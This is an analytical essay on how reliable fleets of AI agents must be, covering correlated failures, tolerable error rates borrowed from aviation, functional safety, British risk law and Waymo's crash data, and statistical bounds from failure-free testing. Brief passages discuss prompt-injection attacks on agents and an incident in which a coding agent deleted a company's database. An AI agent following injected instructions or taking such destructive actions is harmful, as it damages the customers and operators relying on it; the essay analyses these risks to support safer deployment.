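Safety engineers face the same problem when they install spare equipment. A nuclear plant may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over if the other breaks, but a flood could disable both. The beta-factor model splits each pump's probability of failure, q, into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from common causes that disable every pump at once, and the rest comes from independent faults. The chance that both pumps fail is then approximately

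βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The table shows the result if each pump has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when the plant needs it.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two pumps fail | All of three pumps fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a third pump to a system that needs only one makes total failure a thousand times less likely if each pump fails independently one time in a thousand. If only 1% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables all the pumps at once, the third pump reduces the risk by less than a tenth.

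The same applies to AI reviewers. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 10% of wrong refunds. If their misses are independent, 1% of wrong refunds get past both. If 30% of their misses have a common cause, about 3.5% get past both. If the reviewers always miss the same refunds, the second one adds nothing.

Dependence between failures matters much less when every safeguard has to work. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers of checks, each covering a different aspect of safety. They point out that the layers' individual probabilities are enough to calculate a lower bound on the system's safety. If each layer holds 99.9% of the time, all three hold at least 99.7% of the time, however their failures are related. If the failures were independent, the figure would be almost the same.

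Fleet A has a β of 0 and fleet B has a β of 1. A fleet with a β of 0.1 would make about nine independent errors a day and have a 10,000-error day about once in 27 years. After ten years, its operator would most likely have seen only the nine or so errors a day and might conclude that β was zero. Engineers can estimate β for pumps from the failure records of many plants, but nobody appears to have published comparable records for AI agents.

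The model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause affects every component, but a faulty payment tool, for example, would affect only the agents that make payments.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tried to make failures independent by having several teams each write a version of the same program and letting the majority decide each result, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately, using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same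 million test cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

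The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a shared university doesn't explain the overlap. Some students made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student overlooked one of the two possibilities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also hypothesize that testing tends to catch the faults unique to one program, so shared faults are more likely to remain. If the same is true of AI agents, their errors may become more alike as developers make them more reliable.

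Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccurate statements in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original conclusion covered only one fairly small program. Knight and Leveson claimed that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of the 48 that passed the initial tests, 27 never failed in the million cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. One very poor program accounts for most of the 115, so the ratio of 429 to 115 understates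 how closely the other programs' failures overlapped. The Rust programs had 419 shared failures, compared with an expected five.

Programs written in different languages often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues could compare failures for 146 such pairs, and in 81 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs had drawn the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Even so, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131.

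It is much harder to show that two programs fail independently than to show that their failures overlap. If each program fails once in 100,000 cases and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same case about once in ten billion, so confirming independence would take tens of billions of tests. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability.

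### The same wrong answer from different models

A company might hope that another developer's model would catch its agent's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to examine how often different models make the same mistake. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

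| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

In a third test, 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairings, and their errors were again correlated. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also made more of the same errors, even when they came from different developers. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A company that buys models from two suppliers may therefore have a less diverse set than it thinks.

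Random choice is too low a baseline for how often models should agree on wrong answers, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tests can also contain errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong answer. For six of them, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. But most of the questions that every model missed had a single, correctly marked answer.

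In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for the fact that some wrong answers tempt many models. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair of models, they compared the number of shared wrong answers with the number expected given the pair's error rates and how often other models agreed on wrong answers to the same question. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means the maximum possible, the average excess was between 0.09 and 0.17. It was lowest for pairs whose writing on unrelated topics had the fewest patterns in common. The overlap is therefore real but looks smaller than the comparison with random choice suggests. Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing dissimilar models would make a system more reliable.

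Models that review other models' work also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges of AI answers, the errors of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and one with openly available weights was only 0.07. A weaker reviewer whose errors are less correlated with those of the other models might therefore catch some errors that a stronger one misses, but panels with more independent errors weren't always more accurate when they decided by majority vote.

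*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasts, an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions about future events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. Such correlations can be misleading because an unexpected event pushes everyone's error in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

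### Copies of one model

Copies of a model have more in common than two different models do. They have the same weights (the numbers learned in training), and a company usually gives them the same standing instructions and tools. They differ only in the material they work on and the randomness in their choice of words.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured shared errors in 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. At a correlation of 0.91, thirty answers carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones (30/(1 + 29 × 0.91)). Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of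 only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

Programs written by the same model also have overlapping faults. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and simulated majority votes among their programs. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given when the programs came from more than one model, and 24% when they all came from a single model. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest values a program had to accept.

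Copies of an agent don't always fail together. Even the most consistent agent in the Princeton study sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on at least 14% of tasks when it repeated them. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that the correlation came from the questions. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, they could predict practically nothing about the next answer from knowing that one was further off than the model's average.

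A fleet whose copies all share a weakness can therefore still behave like fleet A. Suppose an agent always misreads one invoice layout, which accounts for one invoice in a million. If ten million unrelated invoices arrive each day, about ten will have that layout, and the daily number of errors will vary no more than fleet A's. But if a large supplier adopts the layout and sends out 10,000 invoices on the first of the month, the fleet will have a day like fleet B's worst. A new tax form or a redesigned website could cause a similar surge in errors. The damage may also fall on very few customers, because the agent will misread nearly all the invoices of a company that buys mainly from that supplier.

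Varying the context helps only if it changes what causes the error. Nogueira and colleagues asked models to write code directly, to reason step by step first, or to look for an unconventional solution, but the choice of instruction hardly changed how much their failures overlapped. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, raising the randomness of the models' word choice changed the groups' error by about 1% at most. An agent that misreads a date because the format is ambiguous will probably still misread it if the request is reworded, but may read it correctly if the context includes the customer's country.

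Shared context can also create correlations. Some of Fortuna and Bertalanič's groups used an older version of the instructions and others used a newer one. For one model, this raised the correlation between answers to the same question from about zero to 0.65, because all members of a group had the same version. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable pattern linking one model's errors on different questions when the model answered each question independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions shared either a random seed, which fixes the model's random choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt.

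An operator who changes the standing instructions for every copy at once takes a larger risk than one who changes them gradually. If the new instructions contain a fault that would cause 10,000 errors a day across all copies, trying them on 1% of the copies first would limit the errors to about 100 a day.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Suppose that in ordinary use, one request in a billion is worded in a way that makes an agent pay the wrong person. A fleet of agents handling ten million requests a day would receive such a request by chance about once every 100 days. An attacker who discovers the wording can send it a thousand times in an afternoon.

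Published success rates vary widely for prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in what an agent reads. Bensalem and colleagues cite rates above 84% on Agent Security Bench, a test of attacks on AI agents, as evidence that single-layer defences leave serious gaps. They also cite near-zero rates against VeriGuard, a system that checks an agent's actions against formally verified policies. Neither figure can be used to predict how often attacks on today's commercial agents succeed, because both depend on the attacks researchers chose and the systems they tested, and a real attacker can keep trying new attacks after earlier ones fail.

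The number of successful attacks also depends on the number of attempts, which the attacker controls. If one action in 10,000 exposes an agent to hostile instructions, a fleet that takes ten million actions a day faces a thousand attempts a day. About 840 would succeed at a success rate of 84%, and about one at 0.1%. Both the success rate and the number of attempts are likely to change, since attackers repeat what works. Copies of an agent with the same weights and instructions will often be vulnerable to the same attack, so even fleet A, which makes a steady ten errors a day, could suffer thousands of successful attacks in one day without any warning in its earlier records.

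Limits that software enforces work regardless of who chose the input. A fleet-wide cap of $20,000 a day on refunds would limit a day's losses from wrong refunds to that amount, whether they came from an attack, a faulty update or a run of unrelated mistakes. It would also block genuine refunds once the fleet reached it, so the operator would have to set it well above the total for a normal busy day.

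## Which error rate is tolerable

Suppose a company decides that its agents may cause ten harms a year. It can turn that number into a limit on their error rate by running the calculation of expected harm backwards. If H is the tolerated number of harms, N the number of actions a year, s the share of actions that are irreversible and u the share of errors that get past the checks, the permitted error rate on irreversible actions is

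p = H / (N × s × u)

A fleet that takes a billion actions a year, 0.8% of them irreversible, takes eight million irreversible actions. If the company can tolerate ten harms a year and a check catches 90% of the errors, it can allow a hundred errors in those eight million actions, which is an error rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 80,000.

If the fleet grows and the company still tolerates only ten harms, the permitted rate falls in proportion.

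| Actions a year | Irreversible actions | Permitted error rate on them | Nines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 800,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 billion | 8 million | 1 in 80,000 | 4.9 |
| 3.65 billion (ten million a day) | 29 million | 1 in 292,000 | 5.5 |
| 10 billion | 80 million | 1 in 800,000 | 5.9 |

Catching 99% of errors instead of 90% would make up for a tenfold rise in volume.

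The limit of ten harms a year is an average. If errors are independent, a company that exactly meets it will see more than ten harms in about 42% of years. To stay at ten or below in 19 years out of 20, the company has to aim for an average of 6.2, which lowers the permitted rate to one in 130,000.

The company still has to choose the figure of ten. Regulators and engineers in older industries have made similar choices, mostly about deaths, and they express their numbers in units that are easy to mix up.

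### Aviation's one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies aircraft system failures by how severe their effects would be. Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives a maximum probability for each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
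| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, Britain's aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems. Systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, such as losing all flight controls, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

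Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives a different account. It starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Systems caused 10% of these, or about four per ten million hours, and it explains the target of one per ten million as a deliberate improvement on that rate. Both accounts start from the accident rate of the time and depend on a round guess of a hundred failure conditions.

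Rabanser and colleagues describe the FAA's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but that limit applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with a hundred conditions at the limit would have one catastrophic error per ten million hours. The FAA adds that its values aren't goals for the accident rate. Besides meeting the limit, the manufacturer must ensure that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe and support its calculation with engineering judgment.

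A limit per flight hour allows more catastrophes as airlines fly more. At one catastrophe per ten million hours, a fleet that flies a hundred million hours a year would have ten a year. The FAA's verbal definition is stricter for a large fleet, because it requires a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the working life of all aircraft of a type. If a particular catastrophic failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a type that flies a hundred million hours in total has a 10% chance of experiencing it. For a type that flies ten times as much, the chance is 63%, which is hard to reconcile with the definition.

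The FAA intends these numbers for "statistically controllable" hazards and doesn't consider it feasible to put numbers on errors by the flight crew. An agent's misunderstanding of a request is more like a pilot's error than a hydraulic pump's failure, so the part of aviation that most resembles an agent's work has no numerical target.

### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants and railways use automatic systems that respond when something goes wrong, for example by closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. IEC 61508, an international standard first published in 1998, covers electronic systems of this kind. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that engineers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) by comparing the existing risk with the acceptable risk. Authorities, companies or society decide what is acceptable, depending on the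 industry.

The standard limits the probability of failure per demand if the function has to act at most once a year, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often or all the time. PR electronics, which sells equipment for such systems, lists these ranges.

| Level | Failures per demand, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent |
| --- | --- | --- |
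| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Pepperl+Fuchs, another manufacturer, gives the same range per demand for SIL 4 and explains this as at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands. Rabanser and colleagues write that SIL 4 requires a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, but don't say that this is a rate per demand. Their limit is also ten times too strict, because 10⁻⁵ is the bottom of the range for rare demands.

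Engineers derive the limit per demand the same way as the company with its ten harms. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the permitted probability of failure is the tolerable rate of accidents divided by the rate of demands. Suppose a plant tolerates one tank explosion in 10,000 years. If the pressure gets too high once every ten years, the valve may fail on one demand in 1,000, but if it gets too high every year, the limit is one in 10,000.

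An agent's error rate per action isn't comparable with the SIL figures per demand, which assume at most one demand a year. A fleet that takes 80,000 irreversible actions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong is at the SIL 4 limit per demand, yet it makes eight such errors a day. The figures per hour can also mislead if it is unclear whether they apply to the whole fleet or to each copy. A limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour allows about one every 11,000 years if it applies to the whole fleet, but about one every 14 months if it applies to each of 10,000 copies running day and night.

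Lundteigen also points out that reliability calculations can't always include systematic faults, which are built into a system rather than caused by wear. The standard therefore regulates how people develop, document and test the system as well as how often it may fail. An agent that misreads every invoice with a certain layout has a systematic fault.

### Britain's limits on the risk of death

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 2001, divides risks into three regions according to a person's chance of dying from an activity in a year. A risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, is generally unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues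 set out the same condition in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose its limit of 1 in 1,000 because workers in the most dangerous jobs already ran roughly that risk. HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite", since most industries do much better and public concern often determines whether a risk is acceptable before the limits do.

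A limit on each person's risk doesn't cap the total harm. If 60 million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, about 60 of them will die each year. HSE accepts that a risk can be low for everybody and still be unacceptable in total, and has a separate criterion for disasters. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if HSE expects such an accident more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the criterion may not suit burst dams or crushes in stadiums. The criterion is even less likely to suit harms such as deleted databases.

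The table shows what each limit leaves free to grow.

| Criterion | Limit | Unit | The expected total grows with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA, each catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ | Flight hour | Hours flown |
| SIL 4, rare demands | 10⁻⁴ | Demand | Number of demands |
| SIL 4, frequent demands | 10⁻⁸ | Hour of operation | Systems running and their hours |
| HSE, member of the public | 10⁻⁴ | Person per year | People exposed |
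| HSE, accident killing 50 or more | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Site per year | Number of sites |

None of these limits caps the total harm an industry may cause. Lowering the permitted error rate as the number of agents grows would therefore be stricter than usual practice, and anyone who proposes it needs to justify it.

### A fixed ceiling on total harm

One argument is that the number of people who deal with the consequences can't grow without limit. If a company's repair staff can handle 50 errors a day, a constant error rate doesn't help them when the fleet doubles, because the number of errors doubles too. The public also tends to react to totals, so it might not notice ten leaked medical files a year but could stop supporting the whole technology if ten leaked every day.

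The main difficulty is deciding whose harms count towards the ceiling. Suppose ten companies each run agents that take a billion actions a year, and each company is allowed ten harms, making a hundred in total. If they merge, the new company is allowed only ten, so it has to be ten times as reliable to do the same work. HSE avoids some of this difficulty by defining a single activity in advance, for example as everything one company controls at one location, or as one railway line. A regulator of agents would have to choose whether to set the ceiling for each company, each product or each underlying model. A ceiling for each company would give a hundred firms separate allowances even if they all built on the same model, with the same faults.

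A ceiling can also increase harm if whatever replaces the system is more harmful. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, argues for judging its cars by crashes per mile because a growing service will have more crashes in total even as each mile gets safer.

### No worse than a person

Many people would accept an agent that makes no more mistakes than a human doing the same job. Replacing the human then leaves the people exposed to those mistakes no worse off on average, and nobody has to decide separately how many harms are tolerable. The comparison requires good records of how often humans fail, and these are better for driving than for most kinds of work.

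By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company publishes their crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

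Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with injuries, compared with about 183 for Waymo. For serious injuries and deaths, the numbers are about 58 and three. Three is a small count, but even at about nine, the top of its 95% confidence range, the reduction would be roughly 85%. Waymo combines serious injuries with deaths, so this figure doesn't measure the reduction in deaths alone.

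Suppose a regulator had allowed Waymo a total of 100 injury crashes. Its cars would have had to stop after about 150 million miles. If people had driven the remaining 122 million miles instead, they would have had about 460 injury crashes, compared with about 80 for Waymo's cars. The fixed limit would have caused far more harm than it prevented.

Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage or injury, but the human benchmark comes from police reports, and many drivers never call the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes that deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are. It also leaves freeways out of the benchmark and gives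 more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Some choices in the comparison could favour Waymo. It includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles. If a Waymo car brakes sharply and the two cars behind it hit each other, the crash doesn't count. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double Waymo's rate, though that would still leave a reduction of about 90%. When Waymo had driven 170 million miles, Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates considered its data incomplete.

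Waymo chose the method and publishes the results itself, so outside checks matter. Other researchers can repeat the analysis because Waymo uses crash reports that the government publishes and identifies which ones it counted. An earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention. The gaps in the data would have to be very large to reverse the result for injury crashes. However, the advantage is smaller for rear-end injury crashes, which fell by only 48% and make up nearly half of Waymo's total. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include any in which a human driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

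The standard set by human drivers also varies by city. They have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a driverless car with a rate of three would be much safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix. These averages include drunk and distracted drivers, so a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver might reasonably want a stricter standard.

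Choosing a human baseline is even harder for an office agent. An airline could compare its refund agent with its average employee, its most careful one, or an employee whose manager checks large refunds. It would also have to know how often those employees send money to the wrong customer, and police reports don't record such mistakes.

Agents that match the human error rate can still increase total harm, because they are cheap enough to take on work that nobody did before. If an agent makes half as many errors per refund as the staff did but handles ten times as many refunds, customers suffer five times as many errors. Waymo has a much larger margin, since at its current crash rate its cars would have to drive 5.6 times as far as human drivers do now to cause as many injury crashes. Even if agents and humans make equally many errors on average, the agents' worst day may be much worse, because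 copies of one agent can fail together.

### Expected benefit above expected cost

If agents do ten times as much work, they cause ten times as many errors, but they also bring roughly ten times the benefit. On this view, it makes no sense to hold the number of harms fixed while the benefits grow. HSE gives the example of electricity, which kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

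The objection is easy to state in numbers. If an action brings an average benefit b and an uncaught error costs L, the net benefit of the whole fleet is

N × (b − s × p × u × L)

The benefit and the loss both grow in proportion to the number of actions, so the agents are worth having at any volume as long as p is below b / (s × u × L). Suppose each action saves two cents' worth of someone's time and each uncaught irreversible error costs $1,000. With the same 0.8% and the same check as before, the break-even error rate is 2.5%. At that rate, a billion actions a year would cause 20,000 harms costing $20 million, equal to the savings. This limit is 2,000 times as high as the one based on ten harms.

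The calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. When a coding agent deleted the PocketOS database, drivers lost their bookings, though they hadn't chosen the agent and gained nothing from the programming time it saved. Economists call a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. A deployment can pass that test while strangers bear the whole loss. The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that people must weigh safety against the benefits they would give up for it, but adds that society may also want to control risks it considers unfair.

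The benefit of an agent may not grow in proportion to the number of actions it takes. A company will probably automate its most valuable tasks first, so the ten-billionth action may save less than the first did, while a wrong payment still costs its victim just as much. One very bad day can also bankrupt a company that makes a profit on average. These points weaken the objection to a fixed limit on harms, but they don't remove it, because when the people who gain from an agent are also the people it harms, there is little reason to insist on a limit of ten harms regardless of volume.

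### Consent and compensation

HSE's risk limit for workers is ten times as high as its limit for members of the public on whom society imposes a risk. Similarly, a programmer who turns off approval prompts to save time has accepted some risk to her own files, but a colleague whose database is on the same server hasn't agreed to that risk. On this view, an error rate is tolerable if the people exposed to it have agreed to it, or if the operator compensates them for their losses.

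Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would rule out almost everything. A hospital can ask its patients whether an agent may handle their records, but a driver can't ask every pedestrian for permission to use the road. In practice, consent often means a clause in terms of service that few people read, and a customer who accepts it can't consent for a stranger who receives a misdirected payment demand.

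Compensation is more practical and often cheap. In the example with savings of two cents per action, an error rate of one in 10,000 leads to 80 harms a year. Paying $1,000 for each would cost $80,000 out of savings of $20 million. An operator that pays for all the harm it causes also has a reason to reduce errors. But victims have to notice the error, trace it to the agent and make a claim. If only one in five does, the operator pays a fifth of the true cost, and the error rate at which it breaks even is five times too high. Money also can't restore the privacy of a leaked medical file or the only copy of ten years' research.

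Combining these tests seems more sensible than choosing one. HSE already does this by setting an upper limit on the risk a person may have to bear and requiring operators to reduce risks below that limit as far as is reasonably practicable. A company that deploys agents could weigh costs against benefits for losses that fall on itself and on customers who understood the risk. For losses that fall on outsiders, it could require agents to do no worse than the staff they replace, and it could pay for the damage. For irreparable losses, a fixed limit is easier to defend because no later payment can put things right.

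### What another nine is worth

If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy claims, that work prevents only a tenth as much harm each time. The table uses the fleet that takes a billion actions a year, with a check that catches 90% of errors.

| Error rate on irreversible actions | Harms avoided a year | Saving at $1,000 per harm | Saving at $100,000 per harm |
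| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | 720 | $720,000 | $72 million |
| From 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ | 72 | $72,000 | $7.2 million |
| From 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 | $7,200 | $720,000 |
| From 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.7 | $720 | $72,000 |

If each extra nine of reliability costs $100,000 a year, the company should buy one when a harm costs $1,000 and three when it costs $100,000. If volume then grows tenfold, every saving in the table also grows tenfold, and one more nine is worth buying in each case. Higher volume therefore lowers the error rate worth aiming for, because a developer can improve the model once and every copy gets the improvement. The objection that benefits grow with volume is right only about the error rate at which agents break even, which stays the same.

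This depends on Karpathy's rule of thumb. If Google's warning is closer to the truth and an improvement can cost 100 times as much as the one before, the second nine would cost $10 million. The company should then stop after the first nine, even if each harm costs $100,000.

Many uses don't need more than 90% or 99% reliability. If an agent searches for articles on a topic and one in ten is irrelevant, the reader skips it and loses a few seconds, as people have done with search engines for decades. An agent that drafts letters for someone to read before sending can make regular mistakes and still save time. In VentureBeat, Nikhil Mungel recommends separate reliability targets for workflows with low, medium and high impact. His standard for dependable business software is about one failure every three months, counting even interruptions that the user fixes by starting again. An operator concerned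 with harm could accept many more interruptions and reserve the strictest reliability targets for payments and deletions.

### Numbers in law

The binding US rule for aviation requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The one-in-a-billion figure comes from FAA guidance, which states that it doesn't have the force of law. British law similarly requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and HSE's limits help its inspectors and policymakers apply those words. None of these figures was meant for AI agents. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an appropriate level of accuracy from high-risk systems without giving a percentage, though a regulator for a particular industry could still set one.

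A limit on the error rate per action would be easy to get around, since an operator can lower the measured rate by counting more harmless steps. A useful rule would have to define the error, for example a payment to the wrong person, and set the limit per payment. It would also have to specify whether the limit applied to one copy of the agent or the whole fleet, and whether it included errors that someone caught in time.

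## What failure-free tests and operation can prove

When a company checks whether its agents make fewer than one wrong payment in a million, the best test result it can hope for is no wrong payments. Even that result is compatible with a range of error rates, and only a very long record without errors rules out rates that matter to a large fleet of agents.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes n payments in a test and gets all of them right. If each payment goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

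(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If n actions produce no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded up from 2.996. Showing that fewer than one payment in a million goes wrong therefore takes about 3 million payments without an error, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence.

The 95% is how often the test catches agents that are slightly too unreliable, not how likely an agent that passes is to meet the limit. If a company tested 100 such agents, about five would pass. How much to trust an agent that passed depends partly on how likely it was, before the test, to meet the limit.

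The same reasoning applies when the test produces errors. The exact binomial bound is then the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many errors or fewer.

| Errors in n trials | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |
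| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

The company has to fix the number of trials in advance. If it kept testing until the results were good enough to pass, it would pass bad agents more than 5% of the time. Published bounds differ slightly in method. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper bound and gives an upper bound of 3.7/n after n trials without a failure.

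A test that allows no errors will often fail agents whose error rate is within the permitted limit. An agent with half the permitted error rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 3 million payments without an error. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would need an error rate 58 times lower than the limit. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer but costs more to run.

The trials also have to be independent. In the Princeton team's airline tests, an agent that broke no rule in its 130 runs would have an upper bound of 2.3% on its error rate per run. But those runs were five repetitions of each of 26 tasks. If repetitions of a task always gave the same result, there would be only 26 trials, and the bound would be 11%. Actions within a run aren't independent either because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, each step depends on what came before it. Counting runs is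 therefore safer than counting actions. Three million clean actions in runs of 40 make 75,000 clean runs, which gives an upper bound of one run with an error in every 25,000.

### What a fleet has to show

After n clean trials, the upper bound on the expected number of errors in N actions is 3N/n. Showing that the fleet will average at most one error in N actions therefore takes 3N clean trials. For the chance of any error in those N actions to be at most 5%, the expected number has to be at most −ln(0.95), or about 0.051. Showing this takes 3N/0.051, or about 58N, clean trials.

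| Claim about a fleet that takes ten million actions a day | Clean trials, for one day | Clean trials, for one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most one error on average | 30 million | 11 billion |
| At most a 5% chance of any error | 580 million | 210 billion |

If the company tested as fast as the fleet works, the easiest of these claims would take three days to establish and the hardest would take 58 years.

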